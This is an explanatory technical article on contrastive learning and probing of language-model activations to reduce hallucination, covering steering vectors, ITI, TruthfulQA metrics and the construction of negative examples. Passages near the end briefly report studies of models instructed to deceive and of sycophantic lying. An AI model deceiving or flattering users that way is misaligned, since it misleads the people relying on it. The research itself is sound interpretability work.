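# Contrastive learning on internal activations to reduce hallucination in language models

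## What is contrasted, and where in the model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. These models often write fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Contrastive learning on internal activations is one family of methods for reducing them. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and they often differ between true and false answers. Researchers collect examples of both, then train a small network, a vector or the model's own weights so that the two groups lie further apart. They use this separation to steer the model towards true answers or to detect false ones.

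The label "contrastive" also covers methods that train nothing and methods that never touch the activations, so the terms need some care.

### Two causes of hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent output that is factually false or is not supported by the source it should be based on. An output can have one of these faults without the other. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797". The added claim may well be true, but it is still a hallucination if the task was to answer from a document that doesn't give that date.

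Models give some false answers because they don't know the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on such errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Changing the activations can't supply a date that the model never stored in training. The best available outcome is then abstention, where the model declines to answer.

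In other cases the model holds the fact and still answers falsely. To find these cases, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times. They treated the fact as held if all six outputs contained the correct answer and as missing if none did, and excluded the rest. Then they changed the prompt. Mistral-7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt included an instruction that merely asked for factual answers. Across all the altered prompts, the models got 4% to 24% of held facts wrong, with the highest rates when the prompt already contained false answers to other questions.

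When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual whatever problems the text contained, models corrected between 9% and 51% of their errors on facts they held, depending on the model and prompt, but never more than 3.2% of their errors on facts they lacked. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) applies the same reasoning to editing activations, which may redirect a model that holds the answer but is unlikely to help one that is uncertain among several candidates. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models that give a false answer with high certainty even though they hold the correct one, so confidence doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of error.

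In the largest models, perhaps most of the problem is repairable. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage in which it originally appeared. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering. The test of recall was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of them in the reverse direction. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share never stored was 85% at 1 billion parameters and still 23% at 27 billion. Much of the research on activations uses open models towards the lower end of that range, so missing knowledge probably limits it more than the figures for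 GPT-5 suggest.

Which of the two causes an error is assigned to also depends on how knowledge is tested. Simhi and colleagues require six correct outputs out of six, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a fact as accessible if the model answers correctly under any equivalent phrasing, changed instruction or sampling setting. The second test will classify many more errors as repairable.

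### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are almost all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two modules. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward module then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither one replaces the vector it receives; as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, each adds its output to what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update, in slightly different notation, as

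$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward modules. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that all the layers read from and write to. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so adding a vector at a single layer can change the final answer. The effects of such an edit are also hard to confine, because every later layer reads the altered sum.

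An activation, also called a hidden state or internal representation, is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer. Researchers can record the residual stream after a layer, the output of a module before it is added to the stream (a 32-layer model has 64 such modules), or the output of a single attention head, many of which run in parallel in each attention module. They also have to choose which tokens to use, such as the last token of the question or every token of the answer. Two methods that both "contrast activations" may therefore compare quite different things.

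### The contrastive loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. A contrastive loss is small when representations of the same class lie close together and those of different classes lie far apart. Take one representation $s$, the anchor. Let $S^+$ be a set of representations from its own class and $S^-$ a set from the other class. The loss is then

$$L(s) = -\log \frac{\sum_{s' \in S^+} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s,s')/\tau)}{\sum_{s' \in S^+ \cup S^-} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s,s')/\tau)}$$

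$\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction is the share of the exponentiated similarities that belongs to the anchor's own class. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) use this form with a temperature of 0.1 to train *TruthX*, which edits activations in a learned truthful space. In work on hallucination, "positive examples" usually means the truthful cases and "negative examples" the hallucinated ones, but in this formula $S^+$ holds the other hallucinated cases when the anchor is hallucinated.

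With a single positive, this is the InfoNCE loss that *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. It amounts to a classification task in which the one positive must be picked out from among the negatives.

Suppose the anchor has similarity 0.9 to one positive and 0.7 to one negative, with temperature 0.1. Dividing by the temperature and exponentiating gives $e^9 \approx 8103$ and $e^7 \approx 1097$. The positive's share is 8103/9200, or about 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13. If the two similarities were equal, the share would be one half and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the loss would be 2.13. The low temperature amplifies the difference between the similarities. With a temperature of 1, similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 would give a loss of 0.60, only slightly below the loss for equal similarities.

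Training follows the gradient, which shows how to change each quantity to reduce the loss. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that, for a single positive, the pull on its similarity equals the total push on the negatives. In the example, each has a strength of 1.19 (the negative's share, 0.119, divided by the temperature), and at equal similarities each would be 5. Pairs that the representation already separates well therefore contribute little. A training step turns the positive towards the anchor and the negative away from it, and moves the anchor along the difference between positive and negative. Cosine similarity ignores length, so training reduces the loss by rotating the vectors, not by lengthening them.

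When there are several negatives, the loss pushes hardest on those nearest the anchor, called hard negatives. At temperature 0.1, a negative at similarity 0.7 receives about 55 times the push of one at 0.3. At temperature 1, the ratio is about 1.5. In Wang and Liu's image experiments, a simpler loss that pushes all negatives equally did considerably worse, unless they selected hard negatives by hand. Extremely low temperatures also hurt, because the loss then pushes away only one or two neighbours.

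Labels such as "true" and "false" give each anchor many positives, and Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared two ways of handling them. The first adds up the positives inside the logarithm, as in the formula above, and the second takes a logarithm for each positive and averages the results. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the second reached 78.7% accuracy and the first 67.4%. Zhang and colleagues use the first. It's unclear whether this hurts their results, since ImageNet has a thousand classes and truthfulness has two.

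If the language model is frozen, contrastive training adjusts an added network that maps the model's fixed activations into a new space. Otherwise, training adjusts the model's own weights, which changes its activations.

### Directions computed without a loss

A much cheaper procedure uses the same examples. Record the activations for truthful cases and for hallucinated cases, average each group, and subtract:

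$$v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

This is the difference in means. It becomes a steering vector when it is added to the activations during generation to change the model's behaviour, usually after being multiplied by a chosen strength. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a length at which adding the vector makes the average false statement look like the average true one to a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses the same subtraction to build a probe, so the same vector can be used both to read a property and to steer the model.

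Contrastive activation addition is a version of this for paired prompts. An earlier technique, Activation Addition, subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another and added the result at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaces the single pair with hundreds, which averages out much of the noise, and adds the vector at every position after the prompt. (When the examples come in pairs, the average of the differences and the difference of the averages are the same vector.)

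Despite the name, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's is not contrastive learning in the strict sense, because it involves no objective or training. It does not change how far apart the truthful and hallucinated activations are, or how much they overlap. The resulting vector also includes every average difference between the two groups. If the true answers in the sample happen to be longer or more hedged than the false ones, part of the vector will point towards length or hedging. A trained encoder can also pick up these accidental differences, and has more freedom to do so.

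The two approaches are closely related. For unit-length vectors, the formula above implies that as the temperature grows very large, the loss moves a truthful anchor along the difference in means. Subtracting the means therefore resembles one step of contrastive learning in which easy and hard examples count equally. Wang and Liu's results suggest that equal weighting works poorly for training image models, which is some reason to expect a benefit from the full loss, though it isn't evidence about hallucination.

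### Contrasts between outputs

Contrastive decoding works at the other end of the model, on the probabilities for the next token. It compares two models, or two layers or two passes of the same model, and favours tokens that gain probability from one to the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, writes the general score for a token $w$ as

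$$\mathrm{score}(w) = a \log p_+(w) - b \log p_-(w)$$

where $p_+$ is the preferred prediction, $p_-$ is the reference, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. DoLa, a well-known example, takes the final layer as the preferred prediction and an earlier layer as the reference.

With invented numbers for the Java Trench example, the final layer might give "Pacific" a probability of 0.45 and "Indian" 0.40, while the earlier layer gives them 0.45 and 0.10. With both weights at 1, "Pacific" scores 0 and "Indian" scores log 4, about 1.39, so the decoder picks "Indian", the correct answer. But a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score higher than both, at about 4.6, so such decoders usually restrict the choice to tokens that are already plausible. Huang points out that growth across layers can also reflect increasing confidence in a mistake. DoLa uses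 the model's internal layers to change the choice of token, and it trains nothing on the activations.

Preference training also compares good and bad cases, but the cases are whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training changes the activations, but the objective does not directly constrain them.

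Accounts differ on how this affects hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite it among the techniques that reduce falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Both could be right if raters recognise a conspiracy theory more easily than a wrong date.

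A paper's title doesn't always show which family its method belongs to. In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) take a true sentence about the footballer Thierry Henry, replace his birthplace "Paris" with "Montreal, Quebec, Canada", and train the model to give the original tokens higher probability and the replacements lower probability. The method trains on contrasting examples, but its main loss is a sum over token probabilities and doesn't measure the distance between two activations.

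### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

Most of the reported gains from these methods are on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories. Its questions, such as what happens if you find a penny and pick it up, test for common misconceptions, so success on them may not carry over to obscure facts.

In the multiple-choice version the model writes nothing. The evaluator supplies the answers and reads off the probability the model gives to each. Suppose the options and probabilities were these (the numbers and most of the wording are made up, and the probabilities add up to 1):

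| Answer | Status | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| You have one more cent | true, marked as best | 0.30 |
| Nothing special happens | true | 0.25 |
| You have good luck for the rest of the day | false | 0.35 |
| Somebody gives you a present | false | 0.10 |

MC1 measures whether the single best answer ranks above the false ones. Here it doesn't, so the question scores 0. MC2 is the total share of probability on the true answers, here 0.55. The benchmark averages each score over all questions. Zhang and colleagues report an MC1 of 34.64% and an MC2 of 51.31% for Llama-2-7B-Chat without intervention.

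In the generation version, the model writes its own answer. One fine-tuned GPT-3 model judges whether the answer is truthful, and another judges whether it is informative. "You will have good luck all day" is informative but false, while "I have no comment" is uninformative but counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. "You will be one cent richer" should pass both tests. True\*Info multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't get a high score by refusing every question. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the shares are 36.96% and 86.29%, which gives a score of about 31.9%.

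A combined score for truthfulness and informativeness can rise while truthfulness falls. In a comparison on LLaMA-33B cited by Huang, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. Informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Combined scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers calculated them in the same way. This comparison counts individual answers that pass both tests, while Zhang and colleagues multiply the two overall shares. Their method would give an initial score of 43.1% (62.5% × 69.0%) instead of 31.7%.

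## Do activations distinguish true answers from hallucinated ones?

If researchers freeze the language model, contrastive training can only rearrange information already in the activations. If the model computed the same activations for a true answer and a false one, no added network could separate them. Training the model's own weights is less restricted, but to generalize to new questions, it also needs some internal difference between true and false answers that is shared across questions.

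Researchers usually test whether activations differ between true and hallucinated answers by training a probe on the activations for some labelled answers and checking how well it classifies the others. A linear probe, the simplest kind, measures how far an activation lies along a single direction.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Much of the later work builds on an experiment with LLaMA-7B, an early open model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question–answer pairs and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token of the answer. Many of the probes did no better than chance. The best one, on a head in the 14th layer, correctly classified 83.3% of held-out pairs as true or false, and a probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

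When LLaMA-7B wrote its own answers, only about 32% were truthful. Li and colleagues take the gap between this figure and the accuracy of judging supplied answers as a sign that the model contains information it doesn't use. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because guessing is right about half the time when judging a supplied answer, and writing an answer has no such baseline.

Their intervention, ITI, tries to close the gap by shifting the output $x$ of selected heads at every generated token:

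$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the truthful direction for that head, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. The method shifts only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the preferred setting. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, True\*Info rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

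The choice of direction made a large difference. LLaMA-7B's True\*Info rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the difference in means, but only to 34.8% with the directions the probes had learned and 31.2% with random directions. So a direction that separates true from false answers well won't necessarily change the model's output much, which is a reason to judge contrastive methods on both separation and their effect on output.

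The directions from TruthfulQA also helped LLaMA-7B rank a true answer above a plausible false one on other datasets, without any retuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

### Where the difference appears

Later experiments report a much clearer separation. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three quantised models, which store each weight in about 4 bits to fit on a consumer graphics card. Each model processed 400 labelled items from each of four datasets. The datasets include FEVER, which contains claims to check against Wikipedia; HaluEval-QA, which supplies a passage with each question; and a synthetic set that pairs true statements with false ones, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin".

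The table gives the AUROC of the best linear probe, with the best layer in brackets. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random false answer as riskier than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 (13) | 0.904 (16) | 0.915 (19) |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998 (15) | 0.998 (18) | 0.997 (19) |
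| FEVER | 0.955 (17) | 0.960 (14) | 0.921 (20) |
| Synthetic | 1.000 (32) | 0.998 (18) | 1.000 (17) |

The signal is strongest around the middle layers of Llama and Mistral and about two thirds of the way through Qwen, except on the synthetic set, where probes are nearly perfect at many layers and the exact peak means little. TruthX also selects the modules to edit by probing accuracy. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network never raised the AUROC by more than 0.01, so in this setting the nonlinear encoders that contrastive methods train would probably capture little that a single direction misses.

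Some features of the experiment make the probes look better than they are. Each figure is for the best of about 30 layers on a test set of about 80 items, and the training items came from the same dataset. More importantly, the answers came from the benchmark rather than the model. A model can easily have distinctive activations for the statement that Berlin is the capital of France, even if it would never say so itself. The errors that matter in practice are the model's own answers, to which it gave a high probability. Servedio et al. (2025) raise a similar objection to earlier studies, many of which rely on unrealistic synthetic statements.

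### Two sources of the signal

Probes do somewhat worse on answers the models wrote themselves. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied such answers from 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. For Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on Natural Questions and 0.89 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

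Luo and colleagues then asked where the probe's information comes from. In the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". They blocked attention from the key words to everything after them and ran the same probe again. They call an answer question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped, and answer-anchored if it hardly changed.

This test defines the groups, so it can't also confirm that they differ in kind. Luo and colleagues therefore ran two others. In the first, they replaced the key words in correctly answered questions with those of another question, which should make the answer wrong. The probe's predictions changed much more often for the question-anchored group. In the second, they deleted the question and showed the model only its own answer. The predictions for the answer-anchored group stayed almost the same.

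It is unclear what the answer-anchored signal consists of. A long answer may contain claims that are true or false on their own, but a short answer such as "Columbia" is true or false only as a reply to a question. For short answers, the probe may be detecting something like how typical the answer looks. The question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects, so the answer-anchored signal seems to matter most where the model knows little.

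Another probe predicted an answer's group from its activations, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93. Using its output to combine two specialised probes raised the detection score for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions from 0.70 to 0.75. Adjusting attention to the question raised it to 0.79. A contrastive loss that pulls all true answers into one cluster and all false ones into another does not account for the difference between the groups, and may perform worse as a result.

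### Hallucinations that resemble recall

Even a signal that comes from the question may not indicate whether the answer is true. For example, a model that wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace may be using the same process that correctly gives it as a place where he lived, since Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call these errors associated hallucinations. In an unassociated hallucination, the model lacks a strong association and produces something that merely fits the sentence, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of a little-known person. To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified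 the error as associated.

They applied this to 12,293 factual prompts built from Wikidata. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. A probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability of the answer did no better than chance at identifying associated errors, with AUROCs of 0.49 for Llama and 0.46 for Mistral.

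The geometry of the activations may explain this. By layer 25 of Llama, activations for unassociated errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, while those for correct answers and associated errors had spread out to about 0.2 and overlapped with each other. When a model recalls little about the subject, the activation mostly reflects the prompt's wording, which many prompts share. The activation depends on the subject when the model recalls a lot about it, whether or not the recalled detail is correct.

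Associated errors behave like correct answers partly because of how they are defined. An error counts as associated only if it relies on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so the category contains the errors most like correct recall in that respect. But Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the activations of the subject and the last token directly, a test they did not use for labelling, and found the same result.

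Information flowing through the question-anchored pathway may therefore show that the model is recalling something about the subject, without showing that the recalled fact is right. A probe can still score well overall, because 84% of Llama's errors in this dataset were unassociated errors, which are easier to detect. Among the least popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%. Systems whose users mostly ask about well-known people and places may therefore produce relatively more of the errors that probes miss.

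Part of what probes pick up may be how difficult a question is for language models in general, rather than something specific to the model that answers it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On standard evaluations, classifiers trained on the model's own activations did no better than classifiers trained on another model's. They suggest that this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

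### Truth relative to the question

Another complication is that the difference may be clear between two answers to the same question and still get lost when answers to many questions are pooled. The best evidence for this comes from the feed-forward modules. One can write such a module's output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$m = \sum_i k_i v_i$$

The vectors $v_i$ are part of the model's weights, while the coefficients $k_i$ depend on the input. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran multiple-choice questions through four models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and looked for coefficients that were highest, or lowest, for the correct option. Most coefficients identified the correct option no better than chance, but a few did much better. On QASC, a science test with eight options per question, a single coefficient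 could reach about 35% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, the most accurate coefficient was consistently higher for one kind of answer than for the other within the same question. Across questions, the values for true and false answers overlapped heavily because each question had its own baseline. For example, using invented numbers, one question might give 5.3 for the true answer and 5.0 for the false one, while another might give 1.3 and 1.0. The true answer has the higher value in both questions, but no single threshold separates the true answers from the false ones.

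True and hallucinated answers can overlap in one coefficient and still be separable in the whole activation, because a probe that uses thousands of numbers can partly correct for the effect of the question. This is presumably how Aiersilan's probes reach 0.9 on TruthfulQA with the questions pooled. Li and colleagues also saw heavy overlap when they plotted the activations of their best single head.

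The choice of comparison matters as well. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction from 50 science questions by averaging the difference between each correct answer and the wrong answers to the same question. Using it to choose answers, Gemma-2-2B scored 66.5% on the science test ARC-Challenge, compared with 44.4% when the model's own probabilities decided. When the researchers subtracted the activation for the question with no answer instead, the score was 27.6%. The second direction mostly captures the fact that some answer is present. And when they used the better kind of direction to classify single answers, with no alternative to compare, its AUROC was just 0.693. (An October 2026 listing gives the paper another title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the researchers may have become more cautious about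 how much the activations add to the model's probabilities.)

If the truth signal in activations is partly relative to each question's baseline, steering is easier than detection. The baseline doesn't matter much when adding a vector, which requires only a direction, but judging a single answer requires a threshold that depends on the baseline. The contrastive loss from the previous section is also hard to satisfy, because it pulls together true answers to quite different questions, so the encoder must learn to discard the baseline. Training on true and false answers to the same question should make this easier, because both answers share whatever comes from the question.

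One steering strength may not suit every question. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, applied ITI to Llama2-Chat-7B at five strengths. The model answered different questions correctly at different strengths, and it answered "What flag is red and has a gold star?" incorrectly at all five.

### Other sentences, tasks and instructions

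A truth direction would be more useful if it worked on material unlike its training examples, such as negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes beat chance (an AUROC of 0.5), which is a low bar, on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also failed on every topic for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the model in TruthX's main TruthfulQA results.

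Some of these failures may come from the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of that form. But between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked almost every true one below the false ones. The same direction began to work for both only in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. According to Poulis and colleagues, the general truth signal at that layer is only about as strong as the one that reverses under negation.

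Bao and colleagues had more success applying probes trained on simple statements to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to answers on TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B were correct. The probe accepted about 80% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected roughly a third of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

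The evidence is less encouraging when the task changes. Poulis and colleagues find that the direction appears later, and generalises worse, when the model has to count or do arithmetic to judge a statement. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, conclude that probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. In two of the small models that Armstrong and colleagues compared, the directions for ARC-Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.15. A vector learned from TruthfulQA may therefore do little for ordinary factual questions in such models, though ITI's modest gains on other datasets show that transfer sometimes occurs.

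*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It tested probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical, and on sycophantic lying, in which the false answer pleases the user. Probes trained on one kind of truth mostly worked on the others but failed on sycophantic lying. A probe trained on all of the data did well throughout. A model may therefore have both general and specific truth directions, and training on a narrow set of examples may find a specific one. This is a reason to train contrastive methods on varied data.

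An instruction can also alter the activations while the facts stay the same. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be deceptive and judge statements incorrectly. Its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. A linear probe on the middle layers could still predict whether the model would output "True" or "False". Since that output was usually the reverse of the truth, those layers evidently still contained information about which statements were true.

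Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Compared with a neutral instruction, the deceptive instruction changed these features sharply in layers 10 to 16, while a truthful instruction barely changed them. A vector computed from honest and deceptive prompts may therefore mainly represent obedience to an instruction to lie, which a hallucinating model has usually not received.

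### Which errors a contrastive objective could reach

Contrastive learning on activations is best suited to questions where the model has learned the right answer and its activations favour that answer over the false one it would otherwise give. Many of TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions are probably like this, which would help explain the large gains on that benchmark.

Unassociated hallucinations are easy to separate from correct answers, but the separation mostly reflects how little the model has recalled about the subject. A contrastive method could use this difference to flag the answer or make the model abstain. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of such questions it had not seen in training, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

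Contrastive learning looks much less likely to work on associated hallucinations. An AUROC of 0.69 leaves a weak signal that an encoder could sharpen, but an encoder trained on frozen activations can't add information to them. Changing the weights didn't help much either. After training on associated errors, Llama refused only 33% of unseen ones. Comparing different answers to the same prompt might still work where classifying single answers fails. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may also have stored the correct answer, Honolulu, and its activations for the two cities might differ in a consistent way. Cheang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers to other prompts, so their results don't settle this.

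## How are the false examples made?

A contrastive loss trains a network to separate whatever two groups of examples researchers choose. If the false examples concern different questions from the true ones, the network can reduce the loss by telling the questions apart, without learning anything about truth. What the network learns therefore depends heavily on the choice of false examples.

### Altered summaries

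One of the first methods to train representations against hallucination was for summarisation, where details can be checked against the article. For *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) first had annotators mark the errors in 600 summaries by the models BART and PEGASUS. On XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, 58.7% of BART's summaries contained at least one detail that the annotators could find in neither the article nor Wikipedia.

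The positives in CLIFF are the reference summary and a copy translated into German and back, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Cao and Wang made the negatives in several ways. One reference summary reports that an emaciated owl from Flintshire is recovering, and they altered it as follows:

- Swapping the place for another one named in the article puts the owl in Bettisfield.
- Blanking out the place and letting BART fill the gap, without reading the article, puts it in "a field in South Yorkshire".
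- Letting a summariser read the article and rewrite everything from the place name onwards produces Nottinghamshire and a new ending at a wildlife centre.

Other false examples were summaries written by the models themselves, chosen because the model gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was right although the article didn't contain it. This filter misses errors to which the model gives a high probability.

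The Bettisfield summary is a hard negative because it differs from the Flintshire summary in one word and both places occur in the article. A network can separate the two only by representing where the owl was found. A summary of a football match would be an easy negative, because its topic alone distinguishes it. Suppose the anchor has similarity 0.9 to its positive, 0.2 to the football summary and 0.85 to the Bettisfield one (the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is about 0.001 with the football summary as the only negative, so training on it changes almost nothing. With the Bettisfield summary instead, the loss is 0.47. Cao and Wang set the temperature to 1, where the two losses would be 0.40 and 0.67. At that setting the loss does little to favour hard negatives, so the researchers have to favour them by choosing which negatives to include.

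CLIFF is contrastive in the strict sense. It averages the last decoder layer's outputs over all the tokens in a summary, passes the average through a small network, and applies the supervised contrastive loss to the network's output, alongside ordinary next-token training. Without the small network, the models wrote more repetitive and nonsensical text.

Cao and Wang also tested whether it matters that the loss acts on activations. They used the same negatives for unlikelihood training, which lowers the output probability of every token in a false summary, including the many tokens that are correct. CLIFF scored higher in 23 of 28 comparisons on QuestEval, a metric that checks whether questions get the same answers from the summary and the article, but the margins were small. For BART on XSum, CLIFF's best score was 33.40, with a combination of different kinds of negatives, compared with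 33.09 for ordinary training.

Human judges saw a larger difference. On XSum, when the negatives were the model's own low-confidence summaries, the judges rated 31.3% of the summaries as more factual than those from ordinary training and 7.0% as less factual. With summaries of other articles as negatives, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%. The two kinds of negative did about equally well on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay closer to the article's wording, so hard negatives seem to have helped most where the model had more freedom to invent details.

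### Mixed spans in dialogue

Sun and colleagues worked on conversations about Wikipedia topics, where the model has to supply facts from memory. In a pilot study of 200 replies by BART, 24% contained false statements and another 27% were irrelevant. The positive examples in their method, MixCL, are the Wikipedia sentences that annotators marked as the right basis for a reply. Some negative examples are other sentences that a keyword search finds for the same conversation. The model generates the other negatives, and a separate tool discards any that the marked sentences support.

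A retrieved negative is usually a true sentence from Wikipedia that is wrong only as a reply to this conversation. MixCL therefore replaces a name, date or phrase in the marked sentence with one of the same type from the negative. For example, this swap produces the false statement that Thierry Henry was born in Montreal.

MixCL's loss acts on token probabilities rather than activations, so it is closer to unlikelihood training than to CLIFF. It differs from unlikelihood training in that it does not penalize the correct tokens in a false sentence.

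Human raters judged 89% of MixCL's replies factual on topics that appeared in its training data, compared with 76% for BART with ordinary training. On new topics, the figures were 87% and 82%. In a separate comparison, the overlap between replies and the marked sentences was 22.3 with the full method, 20.8 with randomly chosen negatives, and 19.1 without the contrastive objective. So a little under half of the improvement came from choosing confusing negatives.

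### Hallucinated captions

Models that describe images provide the clearest evidence that negatives determine what the loss separates. These models have an image encoder, a language model, and a small interface network that turns image features into vectors the language model can process. In *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the interface to bring each image close to its caption. They used captions of other images as easy negatives. For hard negatives, they had GPT-4 rewrite the true caption at about the same length, adding absent objects or wrong details.

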